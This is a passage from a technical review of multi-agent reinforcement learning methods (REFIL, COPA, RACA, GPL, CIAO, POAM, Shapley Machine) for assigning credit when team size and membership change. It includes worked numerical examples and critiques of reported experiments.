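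Iqbal and colleagues first tested this idea in a simple game with eight agents in two teams. Each agent has to reach the same cell as its teammates and can ignore everyone else. When the algorithm used the true teams as its groups, it did not do significantly better than attention QMIX without groups. It did better with random groups, and best with random groups drawn from within the true teams. Varied groupings seem to matter more than correct ones, although the game always had eight agents.

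However, Qᵢⁱⁿ does not estimate the reward an agent's group would get alone. All the units were present when the program collected the data, and training corrects only the combined prediction. Suppose two agents are working on task B, which gives a reward of 12 only if at least two agents work on it, and a split puts each agent in its own group. Their four values must still combine to 12, although a lone worker would get no reward. The model learns what reward small groups get alone only if teams that small also appear in training.

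### What the StarCraft experiments found

The researchers used three sets of battles. The two sides always had the same units, and the program generated new teams for each battle.

| Scenario set | Units on each side |
|---|---|
| 3-8sz | 3 to 8 Zealots and Stalkers |
| 3-8csz | 0 to 2 Colossi, plus 3 to 6 Stalkers and Zealots |
| 3-8MMM | 0 to 2 Medics, plus 3 to 6 Marines and Marauders |

The 2020 version reports win rates as learning curves, with six runs of each method and no exact figures. It compares REFIL with four alternatives:

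- **Attention QMIX**, which is REFIL without the random groups.
- **Attention VDN**, which adds up the agents' values instead of using a mixing network.
- **REFIL with a sum**, which uses random groups but no mixing network.
- **Mean pooling**, which replaces the attention layers in attention QMIX with plain averages.

REFIL had the highest win rate in all three sets. REFIL with a sum in place of the mixing network did much worse than attention VDN, so random groups helped only with a mixing network. The researchers explain that the same small group can fare very differently depending on what surrounds it, and that a sum cannot adjust for this. Mean pooling also performed poorly.

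When the researchers set λ to 1, so that the model learned only from randomly split teams and not from ordinary training, it learned nothing significant. They suggest this is because agents act with all visible units in view, and the program computes the targets that way too. REFIL also took about 24 hours to train, compared with 16 for attention QMIX.

Some of REFIL's gain is unrelated to varying team size. A version of REFIL without attention beat QMIX in two of three standard StarCraft scenarios with fixed teams.

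In Iqbal and colleagues' experiments, the number of units at the start varies from battle to battle, and teams shrink as units die, but no unit ever joins a battle in progress. Cohen and colleagues, who developed MA-POCA, say that the method does not address a variable total number of agents. This is fair about arrivals during a battle but wrong about changes between battles. The number of enemies also has an upper limit, because each one needs a tag and a matching attack action.

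The test battles came from the same sets as the training battles, so these results do not show that REFIL works with team sizes absent from training. *Code for Randomized Entity-wise Factorization for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) includes a set labelled 6-11m, but lists it under debugging and additional scenarios, separately from the three sets in the paper.

### COPA and RACA on unfamiliar teams

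In *Coach-Player Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Team Composition*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021) tested REFIL and their own method, COPA, on larger teams than those used in training. In COPA, a "coach" network sees the whole map and periodically sends each agent a list of numbers, called a strategy. Each agent sees only its surroundings and uses them and the latest strategy to choose its actions. COPA also uses the coach's encoding of the state to generate the mixing weights.

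The researchers give an example of why agents may need this information. For each job, a team earns the skill of the best agent that takes it, minus 1 for each additional agent that takes it. An agent with skill 2 should take the job if its only teammate has skill 1, since the team then earns 2. If the teammate has skill 3, the agent should leave the job to it, and the team earns 3. An agent that does not know who its teammates are cannot make the right choice in both cases, however accurate its credit was in training.

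In Liu and colleagues' main task, agents of different speeds and abilities collect resources, bring them home and chase off an invader. The researchers trained on teams of two to four and tested on teams of five and six. In a third test, the team started with four agents, and the program added or removed one every 8 to 12 steps, keeping the total between two and six. The table shows the average reward per episode.

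| Method | Five agents | Six agents | Changing team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written greedy rule | 115.3 | 142.4 | 71.6 |
| REFIL | 90.5 | 109.3 | 61.5 |
| Attention QMIX | 96.9 | 115.1 | 66.2 |
| Attention QMIX, agents see everything | 157.4 | 179.6 | 114.3 |
| COPA, coach sends strategies every four steps | 175.6 | 203.2 | 124.9 |

REFIL scored lower than attention QMIX in all three tests, which counts against the idea that random groups help with unfamiliar team sizes. It also gained only 18.8 from a sixth agent, compared with 27.1 for the greedy rule and 27.6 for COPA.

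Most of COPA's advantage seems to come from better information. With five agents, giving attention QMIX's agents a full view closed about three-quarters of the gap to COPA. But in a firefighting game, with training on teams of three to five robots and testing on teams of two to eight, attention QMIX did worse with a full view than with a partial one, and COPA did best.

These results cannot show how much of the difficulty comes from team size, because the agents in the resource task also had abilities that did not appear in training, and the researchers do not report test scores for teams of two to four under the same conditions. The researchers also used a harder version of the StarCraft task 3-8sz, with scattered units and short sight, where REFIL won 12.9% of battles and COPA won 26.1%. COPA used random groups there too, because random groups had improved attention QMIX's results. But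 these battles had the same range of team sizes as the training battles.

*RACA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2022) added a graph that links two agents if either can see the other. A graph network passes information along these links and produces non-negative weights for the agents' values, which then go into QMIX's mixing network. Attention lets each agent observe any number of teammates.

In one test, the researchers trained five Marines against six and then had six Marines fight six. RACA's learning curve was above those of the baselines, including attention QMIX, which is RACA without the graph. This suggests that the graph helped the agents learn policies that also worked in a larger team. However, the researchers rate equal teams as easy and teams facing one extra enemy as hard, so the added Marine made the task easier as well as unfamiliar. This was also the only test that changed the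 number of units, as the others changed only their types or positions.

### Whether the credit is right at a new size

The agents do not need the mixing network during play, so playing well at a new team size is not evidence of correct credit assignment. RACA uses QMIX's original mixing network, so the one trained for five Marines could not accept six values. The test with six Marines therefore evaluates the agents' policies, not how RACA would divide credit among six.

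A team can also play perfectly even when its estimated team value is badly wrong, as with the reused additive fit on task A. These errors matter if training continues with the larger team, because the training target includes the team value.

Attention QMIX can make errors of this kind even when it fits its training teams perfectly. Suppose the agents are identical, do the same work, and have features that do not include team size. Attention then gives the same output for any number of agents, as with MA-POCA's group value, so each agent's value and mixing weights stay the same as the team grows. The predicted gain from each extra agent can never fall, because the slope of σ never falls.

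If two workers earn 8 and four earn 12, a model that fits both must predict at least 16 for six. But six workers might earn only 13 if the site is getting crowded. This example is extreme, because StarCraft units differ in position and health, which gives the model other clues to their number.

The replay test proposed for the wildfire task could check this directly. A researcher would take a model trained on teams of three to five, replay states from a team of eight with one agent's action changed from uᵢ to some alternative cᵢ, and compare the change in average return with the change that the model predicts:

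$$Q_{tot}(s,\mathbf{u})-Q_{tot}(s,(\mathbf{u}_{-i},c_i))$$

Even a model trained on teams of eight would misjudge substitutes, so making the same comparison for that model would show how much error comes from the unfamiliar size. The individual values Qᵢ cannot be used for this test because they do not estimate returns on their own. The experiments with REFIL, COPA and RACA measured rewards or win rates, so they do not show how much error the unfamiliar size causes.

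*PC3D* (2026) aims to let agents cooperate without retraining when the team's roster changes. *Post-Training Policy Replication for Strategy-Following Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning across Team Sizes* (2026) describes agents that learn independently, without a mixing network, from observations whose size does not depend on the number of agents. In a team of four, they earned almost the same reward as agents whose observations identified each teammate. Making an agent's input independent of team size therefore need not make it learn worse, at least when the team size is fixed. But these agents have no shared team value, so we can't infer from this result how well a learned decomposition transfers to other team sizes.

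In the tests of REFIL, COPA and RACA, the extra agents also ran policies from the same training process. *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that when the algorithm doesn't control some teammates, treating the team as closed introduces bias and makes it harder to generalise to new teams.

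## One learner among teammates who come and go

A rescue robot may have to work with people, or with robots from other manufacturers, that it has not trained with and does not control. Training one agent, the learner, to cooperate with such teammates is called ad hoc teamwork. In *open* ad hoc teamwork, the teammates also arrive and leave without notice.

Rahman, Höpner and colleagues (2021) introduce Graph-based Policy Learning (GPL) in *Towards Open Ad Hoc Teamwork Using Graph-based Policy Learning* and describe it as the first algorithm designed for this problem. GPL estimates the learner's return as a sum, with one term for each agent present and one for each pair of agents. The sum gains or loses terms as agents join or leave.

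### Credit when only one agent learns

In Rahman and colleagues' formal model, every teammate has a *type*, which determines how it chooses actions, and it keeps that type until it leaves. The learner observes the state and its teammates' past actions, but not their types. At each step the learner receives a reward that depends on everyone's actions, and then the state and the set of agents may change.

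The learner's calculations cannot change its teammates' policies, so instead of dividing reward among trainees, it uses credit assignment only to choose its own actions. To choose well, it must estimate how each teammate's action affects its return. If it estimates values only for its own actions, as in ordinary Q-learning, its teammates' behaviour adds noise to the estimates. A model that also takes their actions as input can account for much of this noise, so it needs fewer episodes to learn.

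The learner's return can differ from the team's. In level-based foraging, one of the games in the experiments, each agent that helps collect an object receives the object's value. A teammate that collects objects by itself leaves fewer for the learner, so it can deserve negative credit even if it does its job well.

### How GPL values an action

At each step, GPL works as follows:

1. **Update the list of agents.** The program keeps a memory for each agent. If an agent has left, the program deletes its memory. If an agent has joined, the program gives it a memory filled with zeros.
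2. **Infer types.** A recurrent network combines each agent's memory with its current features, such as its position, and with shared information, such as the position of prey. The result is a list of numbers that stands for the agent's type. The program never receives the true types.
3. **Predict actions.** A graph neural network, which can process any number of agents, estimates the probability qⱼ(aⱼ) that teammate j will take action aⱼ. It learns from the actions that teammates actually took.
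4. **Value joint actions.** Two further networks, shared by all agents, produce the individual and pairwise terms.

If Nₜ is the set of agents present in state s, the value of their joint action **a** to the learner is

$$Q(s,\mathbf{a})=\sum_{j\in N_t}Q_j(a_j\mid s)+\sum_{\substack{j,k\in N_t\\ j<k}}Q_{jk}(a_j,a_k\mid s)$$

The individual term Qⱼ is what agent j contributes to the learner's return by taking action aⱼ. The pairwise term Qⱼₖ is what agents j and k contribute through their combination of actions.

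The learner has to act before it knows what its teammates will do, so GPL averages this value over the predicted actions. For the learner i, this gives

$$\begin{aligned}\bar Q(s,a_i)={}&Q_i(a_i)+\sum_{j\ne i}\sum_{a_j}q_j(a_j)\bigl[Q_j(a_j)+Q_{ij}(a_i,a_j)\bigr]\\&+\sum_{\substack{j<k\\ j,k\ne i}}\sum_{a_j,a_k}q_j(a_j)\,q_k(a_k)\,Q_{jk}(a_j,a_k)\end{aligned}$$

where every term still depends on s. GPL assumes that teammates choose independently of one another in a given state, so the probability of a pair of actions is the product of two predictions. This saves a great deal of computation. In a team of nine with five actions each, the eight teammates have 390,625 possible joint actions. For each of the learner's actions, the formula needs only 781 terms.

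During training, the program moves the joint value of the actions taken towards

$$r+\gamma\max_{a_i}\bar Q(s',a_i)$$

and calculates the second part for whichever agents are present in the next state s′. As in MA-POCA, credit can therefore pass from one set of agents to the next.

In Rahman and colleagues' experiments, deleting the learner's memory of an agent that leaves is harmless, because a returning agent receives a new random type. In the wildfire task, the same firefighters return, so deleting that memory would force the learner to work out their habits again.

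### A worked example with two teammates

Suppose the learner and its teammates A and B each choose between picking fruit and lifting crates in a one-step task. Each agent that picks fruit adds 4 to the team reward. A lone lifter adds nothing, but every pair of lifters adds 6. The learner receives the whole team reward.

The individual term is then 4 for picking and 0 for lifting. The pairwise term is 6 if both agents lift and 0 otherwise. GPL predicts from past behaviour that A will lift with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.25.

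| Term | Learner lifts | Learner picks |
|---|---|---|
| Learner | 0 | 4 |
| A | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| B | 3 | 3 |
| Learner and A | 4.8 | 0 |
| Learner and B | 1.5 | 0 |
| A and B | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| **Total** | **11.3** | **9** |

The learner should lift. The terms for A, B and the pair are the same in both columns, so they do not affect this choice. They still help in training because they account for the part of the reward that the learner did not cause.

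If A leaves, its three terms disappear. Lifting is then worth 3 + 1.5 = 4.5 and picking 4 + 3 = 7, so the learner should switch to picking. If B leaves instead, lifting is worth 5.6 and picking 4.8, so the learner should keep lifting.

The measured worth of A to the learner depends on what the learner does after A leaves. If the learner keeps lifting, the total falls by 6.8, which is the value a difference reward based on removal would give. If the learner switches to picking, the total falls by only 4.3. A difference reward that holds the learner's action fixed therefore overstates how much the learner needs A.

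Now suppose agent C, which only picks fruit, replaces A. With no history of C's actions, GPL might predict that C will lift half the time. The expected gain from lifting would then be 4.5, with 3 from working with C and 1.5 from working with B. This is more than the 4 from picking, so the learner lifts. After GPL has learned that C never lifts, the expected gain from lifting drops to 1.5 and the learner picks fruit.

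A learner could instead look for the best joint action and do its part. It would keep lifting beside C, because three lifters would earn 18. Rahman and colleagues average over predicted actions because teammates that the algorithm doesn't control may not do what would be best for the learner.

### The experiments

Rahman and colleagues tested GPL in three games. Teammates came and went at random in two of them. In the third, they left when an opponent shot them.

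| Game | Task | Steps present | Steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level-based foraging | Collect three objects on a grid, some of which need several agents | 15 to 25 | 10 to 20 |
| Wolfpack | Catch moving prey, with at least two hunters next to it | 25 to 35 | 15 to 25 |
| FortAttack | Defend a fort against attackers for 200 steps | Until shot | Up to 80, longer if the shooter was close |

In foraging and Wolfpack, the teammates followed hand-written rules or policies from earlier training. Some moved greedily towards the nearest target, for example, while others took account of where their teammates were. In FortAttack, they followed existing trained policies. Every arriving agent received a random type. Teams had at most three members in training and five in testing, and in FortAttack these limits applied to both sides.

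The single-agent baselines estimated the value of the learner's actions alone, not of joint actions. They used either a fully connected network with placeholders for absent agents or a graph network, and some also received action predictions like GPL's as extra inputs. Two multi-agent methods, DGN and MADDPG, trained a whole team together, and the researchers then placed one member among the unfamiliar teammates. The table shows average returns in teams of up to five.

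| Method | Foraging | Wolfpack | FortAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPL, Q-learning version | 2.32 | 36.36 | 14.20 |
| GPL, version with a random policy | 2.40 | 37.61 | 16.82 |
| Fully connected network | 1.41 | 20.57 | −3.51 |
| Fully connected network with predictions | 1.22 | 14.24 | −3.51 |
| Graph network | 2.07 | 8.88 | 7.01 |
| Graph network with predictions | 1.80 | 30.87 | 8.12 |
| DGN | 0.64 | 2.18 | −5.98 |
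| MADDPG | 0.91 | 19.20 | −4.83 |

GPL had the highest average in every game, although its Q-learning version was not significantly better than the single-agent baselines in foraging. The most informative comparison is with the graph network that also predicts teammates' actions, because it differs from GPL mainly in how it uses those predictions. GPL uses them as weights in the formula above, whereas the baseline has to learn how to use them.

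The evidence that graph networks themselves help with larger teams is less consistent. They helped in foraging and FortAttack, but in Wolfpack the plain graph network scored less than half as much as the fully connected one.

The FortAttack comparison also somewhat favours GPL. In the other two games, the researchers chose network sizes and training settings that worked for the fully connected baseline. They couldn't get that baseline to learn in FortAttack, so they chose settings that worked for GPL and used them for all the single-agent methods.

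Rahman and colleagues attribute the poor results of DGN and MADDPG to unfamiliar teammates. DGN's Wolfpack scores in larger teams fit this explanation, since it earned 9.36 with partners from its own training and 2.18 with unfamiliar ones. But MADDPG earned −1.15 with partners from its own training and 19.20 with unfamiliar ones. The higher score may be due more to the unfamiliar partners' skill than to MADDPG's, and MADDPG seems to have been a weak policy in larger teams with either set of partners.

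The researchers had several simple rules available as teammates but used none as a baseline. A simple rule matched the neural networks in the MOASEI wildfire task, so it would be useful to know how much reward a hand-written hunter would earn in the learner's place in Wolfpack.

### What the pairwise terms learned

Rahman and colleagues looked at the pairwise terms to find out why GPL did well in FortAttack. There, the agents in the formula include the attackers, so a pair can consist of a defender and an attacker. The researchers took the term for a defender j shooting while attacker k was within range, and averaged it over all the actions that k could take:

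$$\bar Q_{jk}=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a_k}Q_{jk}(\text{shoot},a_k\mid s)$$

where |A| is the number of actions. This quantity rose during training, and its correlation with GPL's return was 0.85. GPL also learned negative values for situations in which a defender was within an attacker's range.

The researchers argue that GPL earns higher returns mainly because of its pairwise terms. One network computes these terms for all defenders, so a teammate's successful shot also raises the estimated value of the same shot by the learner. The learner can therefore learn that shooting is useful before it has hit anyone. A baseline has to land a shot itself to get the same information, and a trained attacker may shoot it first.

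The explanation is plausible, and GPL's shooting improved faster than the baselines'. The correlation adds little support, because almost anything that improves steadily during training will correlate with the return. The baselines' value estimates are stronger evidence that they had not learned how valuable their teammates' shots were. The fully connected networks gave higher values to states with no attacker in any defender's range than to states with one in range, and the graph networks mostly failed to distinguish the two.

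In Wolfpack, a teammate's individual term was higher the closer the teammate stood to the prey that the learner was hunting. Like VDN's individual values, this term may predict the return well without measuring the effect of the teammate's action. For the pairwise terms, however, the researchers compared pairs of actions that led to a capture with other pairs that the same hunters could have chosen. The difference in favour of the successful pairs grew during training.

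### CIAO: the same sum as a cooperative game

GPL's formula was a practical choice, with no theory to explain why a sum of individual and pairwise terms should represent good teamwork. In *Open Ad Hoc Teamwork with Cooperative Game Theory*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) derive the formula from a game in which agents have preferences about whom they work with, and use the theory to modify GPL into an algorithm called CIAO.

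An *affinity graph* has a point for each agent and a line between agents that affect each other. The weight w(j, k) is the value agent j gets from being in a team with agent k. An agent's preference for a team is the sum of its weights for the other members. A team is stable, or in the *strict core*, if no group of members could break away so that none of them is worse off and at least one is better off. If no weight is negative and an agent alone gets zero, the full team is always stable, because leaving a member behind never makes anyone better off.

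In CIAO, the weights depend on the state and on the agents' actions, so the learner can change them through its behaviour. Wang and colleagues set the learner's reward equal to the sum of all the agents' preferences. Each preference consists of what an agent would get alone plus what it gains from each partner. If we add these up over all agents and all future steps, we get GPL's individual and pairwise terms. The theory then adds several conditions:

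| Condition | Purpose |
|---|---|
| No pairwise term is negative | An agent gets at least as much in the team as alone |
| No individual term is negative | An agent never prefers absence to being alone |
| Each pairwise term is the same for both agents | Affinity is mutual |
| The individual terms balance | Affinity is mutual |

The balance condition depends on the graph. CIAO-S uses a *star graph*, which connects the learner to each teammate but not the teammates to one another. Its training penalizes any difference between the learner's individual term and the sum of its teammates' individual terms. CIAO-C, like GPL, uses a *complete graph*, which connects every pair of agents. Its penalty pushes each teammate's individual term towards the learner's.

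The conditions are meant to guarantee that a policy exists under which no agent has an incentive to leave. However, Wang and colleagues construct the teammates' preferences from the learner's reward and do not measure what the teammates want. In their experiments, teammates leave when their time runs out, regardless of their preferences.

The conditions also make the terms less useful as a measure of each agent's contribution. In the worked example, a lifter adds nothing by itself and a fruit picker adds 4, so their correct individual terms are 0 and 4. If the learner lifts while B picks, the complete graph's penalty pushes the two agents' terms closer together.

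The ban on negative terms also makes CIAO poorly suited to games such as Baton Pass, where agents get in one another's way. Suppose the learner earns 12 alone but only 8 when a clumsy teammate blocks its path. The learner's own term has to be 12 to fit the first case, and the teammate's terms can only add to it, so a model that keeps the learner's term unchanged when the teammate arrives cannot predict 8.

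### Whether the conditions help

Wang and colleagues compared CIAO with GPL in foraging and Wolfpack, using five random seeds. They trained in teams of up to three agents and tested in teams of up to five and up to nine. They report the results in charts, without exact returns. CIAO-C outperformed GPL in most of these tests. CIAO-S tended to do better than CIAO-C in smaller teams and worse in larger ones. With at most three agents, the methods performed similarly in foraging, while CIAO-S was clearly the best in Wolfpack.

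The researchers suggest that a learner in a large team has to influence some teammates through others, which the star graph leaves out. But the term for a pair of teammates does not depend on the learner's current action, so it cannot directly change which action the learner chooses. Any advantage of the complete graph must come from better estimates of the team's rewards, including those in later steps, after teammates have reacted.

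To test the conditions, the researchers trained versions of CIAO that broke them. Forcing the pairwise terms to be negative made performance much worse in the main experiments. But in a version of foraging without the teammate trained by reinforcement learning, the same constraint did not have the expected effect on CIAO-C in teams of up to three and up to five, and the researchers could not explain why. The balance penalty did not help consistently in foraging either. None of the variants they describe allows pairwise terms of either sign while keeping CIAO's other conditions, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain over GPL comes from banning negative terms.

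Arrivals are also a problem for the theory, which gives an agent no value before it joins, even though the learner's expected return rises when a useful agent appears. The equation that links the value of one step to the next therefore fails whenever an agent arrives. Wang and colleagues keep these steps in the training data because they are rare. By a rough calculation, if two teammates in foraging each stay for 20 steps and then stay away for 15, an agent arrives in about 6% of steps. Removing these steps made little difference in teams of up to five.

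Leaving out the steps on which teammates arrive is harmless here because the learner cannot affect who arrives. If it could recruit a teammate, leaving out those steps would also remove the credit for recruiting.

### Effects that pairs cannot capture

Pairwise terms cannot exactly represent a reward that depends on three agents' actions and cannot be broken down into contributions from pairs. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that their formula can reduce returns for certain reward functions, and the reward in Wolfpack is an example. Each hunter in a successful pack receives a reward equal to twice the pack's size, while a hunter next to the prey without a partner loses 0.5.

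Suppose the learner and two teammates are each one step from the prey, and each either moves next to it or stays back. The learner gains −0.5 by moving if neither teammate moves, 4 if one does and 6 if both do. The first partner therefore adds 4.5 to the learner's gain, and the second adds only 2. A model with only individual and pairwise terms must add the same amount for each identical partner, so it cannot fit all three gains.

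The table shows the least-squares fit when every combination of actions is equally common. The last row reuses the fitted terms for a third identical teammate, assuming that a teammate that stays back does not affect the learner's gain.

| Teammates next to the prey | Learner's true gain from moving | Gain according to the fit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 4 | 3.375 |
| 2 | 6 | 6.625 |
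| 3 | 8 | 9.875 |

The errors are modest in the team that supplied the data, but a learner following the model would wrongly approach the prey alone. With a third teammate, the error triples from 0.625 to 1.875. The sum includes only immediate rewards, but in the real game the learner's position and later rewards also matter. GPL's good results in Wolfpack show that it can tolerate errors of this kind, at least in teams of up to five.

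### Hidden and unfamiliar teammates

GPL and CIAO assume that the learner observes the full state, so it always knows who is present. *A General Learning Framework for Open Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Rahman, Carlucho and colleagues, 2023) extends GPL to learners with a limited view. Before calculating any values, such a learner must estimate the hidden state, the teammates it cannot see, and what those teammates are doing.

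They compared several ways of making these estimates. Particle filters, which keep many guesses about the hidden situation and update them as observations arrive, were much better at tracking whether unseen teammates existed. But learners based on autoencoders, networks that compress observations into a short description, earned significantly higher returns. The autoencoders' descriptions contained more accurate information about the state and the teammates' actions, which suggests that knowing what teammates are doing helps a learner more than having an accurate count of them.

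All these methods are limited because the learner infers types from experience with similar agents. Rahman and colleagues drew test teammates from the same pool as training teammates, so their main tests show whether GPL can handle larger teams and new combinations of agents, but not new kinds of agent. They expect poor value estimates if the type network cannot classify teammates well, which could happen if the team changes very quickly.

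Wang and colleagues also tested CIAO with teammate types that were absent from training. It performed better than GPL overall, and the star-graph version performed better with new types than the complete-graph version. But three of the four new types in Wolfpack were variants of hunters from training, with an added rule about waiting for a partner near the prey, and the fourth moved at random.

The teammates also had fixed policies. A human partner might learn from the learner's behaviour during the task, or change plans after watching it fail. GPL's recurrent network could in principle detect such a change, since it updates its estimate of each agent's type at every step. But no teammate in the experiments changed type while present, so the network was never trained on such changes.

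## Several learners in a partly controlled team

GPL and CIAO train one agent to work with teammates that the algorithm doesn't control. But a warehouse company may own several of the robots in a team, and it can train them to cooperate with one another as well as with other companies' machines. *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Wang, Durugkar and colleagues, 2024) defined this problem and proposed POAM, an algorithm that gives every learner the whole team reward. A later method, the Shapley Machine, is designed to give each agent its Shapley value without estimating what smaller teams would earn. It often outperforms POAM, but the values it learns are probably not Shapley values.

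### Drawing a new team for each episode

In n-agent ad hoc teamwork, the algorithm controls a set of agents C, the learners, and does not control another set U, the outsiders. At the start of each episode, the program picks a number N, then draws N learners from C and M − N outsiders from U to form a team of M. The algorithm looks for policy parameters θ that maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{team}\sim X(U,\,C(\theta))}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}r_t\right]$$

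where X is the drawing procedure, which the algorithm cannot influence. If N is always 1, this is ad hoc teamwork with a single learner. If N equals M, it is ordinary cooperative learning.

In the experiments, N is equally likely to be any number from 1 to M − 1, so the mix of learners and outsiders changes from one episode to the next. The team size, M, is fixed for each task.

Wang and colleagues use a small game to show why training one learner and copying it may not be enough. Three agents each choose 0 or 1, and the team wins if exactly one of them chooses 1. Outsiders choose 1 a third of the time. A single learner with two outsiders wins with probability 4/9 whatever it does, so an exact counterfactual baseline gives it no credit, on average, for either choice, and it may learn any policy.

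With two learners and one outsider, the learners can win with probability 2/3 if one always chooses 0 and the other always chooses 1. Two copies of the same learner that choose 1 with equal probability, independently of each other, win at most 4/9 of the time. A learner that trains alone cannot learn that its choice matters, because the choice affects the chance of winning only once another learner has settled on 0 or 1.

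The test used episodes of 25 rounds, with 3 points for each win. The best possible average with two learners is 50. POAM scored 48.9, compared with 22.5 for a version trained with a single learner and then copied. Two copies that always chose 0 would have scored 25 on average.

### How POAM works

POAM stands for Policy Optimization with Agent Modelling. For each learner, it works as follows:

1. **Describe the team.** A recurrent network turns the learner's own observations and actions so far into a list of numbers, the team embedding.
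2. **Check the description.** During training, two more networks use the embedding to predict what every teammate is observing and doing. Their errors train the recurrent network.
3. **Choose an action.** The policy takes the learner's observation and the embedding as input.
4. **Predict the return.** A critic estimates the team's return from the learner's history and the embedding.

All learners share these networks, but each one learns separately with PPO, so the number of learners can change without changing the size of any input. The credit for an action is roughly the team's return minus the critic's prediction. If a teammate does something unexpectedly useful, every learner's credit rises. The embedding reduces this noise when it helps the critic's prediction account for what teammates will do.

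The critic also trains on the outsiders' experience. Outsiders are competent from the start, so they reach rewarding situations before the learners can. The policy trains only on the learners' actions, because PPO's updates are sensitive to data from other policies. In predator–prey and one StarCraft task, POAM did significantly worse when the critic was trained without the outsiders' data.

### POAM's results

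In the predator–prey task, a team of three earns 1 point for each step in which at least two members touch the prey. In the four StarCraft tasks, three to ten units fight a larger enemy group. For example, 5v6 means five Marines against six, and 3s5z means three Stalkers against five Zealots.

The outsiders came from teams trained with VDN, QMIX, MAPPO, IPPO (independent PPO) or IQL (independent Q-learning). Such teams often cooperate poorly with unfamiliar agents. In predator–prey, QMIX teams scored 23.3 on their own but 4.4 on average when mixed with teams trained with the other algorithms.

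POAM reached a higher final return than the baselines in predator–prey, 5v6 and 3s5z. In 8v9 and 10v11, POAM without agent modelling eventually did about as well as full POAM. This is plausible because the embedding contains no information beyond the learner's own history. Both versions did worse with outsiders from new training runs than with familiar ones, but full POAM did significantly better than the version without agent modelling in three of the five tasks.

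The table compares two simpler approaches in mixed teams. QMIX had the best average of the five fixed-team algorithms in every task.

| Task | Team size | QMIX, trained in a fixed team | One learner, trained with outsiders and copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predator–prey | 3 | 4.4 | 9.1 |
| 3s5z | 3 | 13.8 | 19.1 |
| 5v6 | 5 | 11.1 | 11.1 |
| 8v9 | 8 | 16.8 | 14.3 |
| 10v11 | 10 | 18.3 | 15.9 |

Copying worked well in teams of three and poorly in teams of eight and ten. These scores average over every possible mix, so a team of three contains 1.5 copies on average and a team of ten contains five. The tasks differ in more than team size, but the researchers found that the copied learner's performance declined as the number of copies increased, which supports training the learners together.

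### From the Shapley axioms to a learning rule

Earlier algorithms estimated Shapley values for fixed teams. SQDDPG (2020) estimates them with a network and a random sample of groups, and uses the estimates in place of the usual action values in training. Ding and colleagues, who later adapted this method, say it seriously affects the speed and stability of training. SHAQ (2022) uses the Shapley value in Q-learning. According to *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, SHAQ's designers proved that a Shapley value exists for a team that shares one reward over many steps, and based the algorithm on the construction in their proof.

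Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Shapley Machine*, proposed training agents' values to satisfy the Shapley axioms instead of computing the formula. *An Axiomatic Framework* develops this idea. It starts by writing the value of the whole team 𝓜 as a sum with one term for each non-empty group of agents, or coalition:

$$v(\mathcal M)=\underbrace{\sum_{C\subseteq\mathcal C}k_C}_{\text{internal cooperation}}+\underbrace{\sum_{C\subseteq\mathcal M,\;C\not\subseteq\mathcal C}k_C}_{\text{external teamwork}}$$

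Here 𝓒 is the set of learners in the team, and k_C is the part of the value that requires every member of C and is not already accounted for by smaller coalitions. In task B from the hand-worked examples, two agents earn 12 together and nothing alone. If one is a learner and the other an outsider, all 12 is external teamwork. In task C, where each agent earns 4 by itself, the learner's 4 is internal and the outsider's 4 is external.

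The internal terms always add up to v(𝓒), what the learners would earn by themselves. External teamwork is therefore v(𝓜) − v(𝓒), the amount the team would lose if all the outsiders left. The algorithm never calculates these two parts. The researchers use the split to argue that the algorithm must account for coalitions with outsiders.

They then turn each axiom into part of the algorithm:

| Axiom | Part of the algorithm |
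|---|---|
| Efficiency | A shaped reward for each agent, and a penalty if the agents' values do not add up to the team's return |
| Linearity, a stronger form of additivity | A training target that mixes returns over different numbers of steps |
| Symmetry | One network shared by all agents |

The Shapley Machine uses all three, while the Banzhaf Machine leaves out efficiency and gives every agent the whole team reward. The researchers added each to both POAM and IPPO, which is POAM without agent modelling.

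### What the shaped reward does

The shaped reward for agent i is

$$\phi_i=r_t-\alpha\sum_{j\ne i}\bigl[V_j(s_t)-\gamma V_j(s_{t+1})\bigr]$$

The bracketed term is agent j's share of the current reward, as predicted by j's value. In the theory, α is 1, so agent i receives the current reward minus the other agents' predicted shares. For an outsider, the program gives the learners' critic the outsider's observations and an ID number that no learner is using.

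Suppose there are two agents and no discounting. The table shows their values before and after a step, and their shaped rewards for two possible team rewards.

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value before the step | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Value after the step | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Shaped reward if the team earns 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Shaped reward if the team earns 6 | 3 | 5 | 8 |

The values predict a team reward of 4. If the team earns 4, agent 1 receives 4 − (6 − 3) = 1 and agent 2 receives 4 − (4 − 3) = 3, so the shares add up to the team reward.

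If the team earns 6, the shaped rewards add up to 8. Agent 1's reward of 3 and remaining value of 3 add up to 6, which is 2 more than its earlier value of 4. Agent 2's reward of 5 and remaining value of 3 add up to 8, also 2 more than predicted. Both agents get credit for the whole surprise, even if only one of them caused it.

This is true in general. With α = 1, the difference between what agent i gets and what its value predicted is

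$$\phi_i+\gamma V_i(s_{t+1})-V_i(s_t)=r_t+\gamma\sum_j V_j(s_{t+1})-\sum_j V_j(s_t)$$

The right-hand side is the same for every agent, so the full shaped reward trains all the learners' policies on the same signal. It also depends only on the sum of the values, which is all the efficiency axiom fixes. Shifting value from one agent to another would therefore leave the training errors unchanged, as in VDN.

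The experiments used an α of only 0.01 because inaccurate values early in training could make learning unstable. With this α and a team reward of 6, the agents in the example would receive 5.97 and 5.99.

The penalty on the total is also weak, with only a fiftieth of the weight of the loss that fits each agent's value to its own shaped reward. Suppose two identical agents earn the team a single reward of 12 and the episode ends. Their Shapley values are 6 each. With the researchers' settings for predator–prey, the training losses would be lowest when each agent's value is about 11.7, for a total of 23.3. This calculation leaves out the program's rescaling of rewards, but it shows how little the settings enforce efficiency.

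### Matching coalitions to returns

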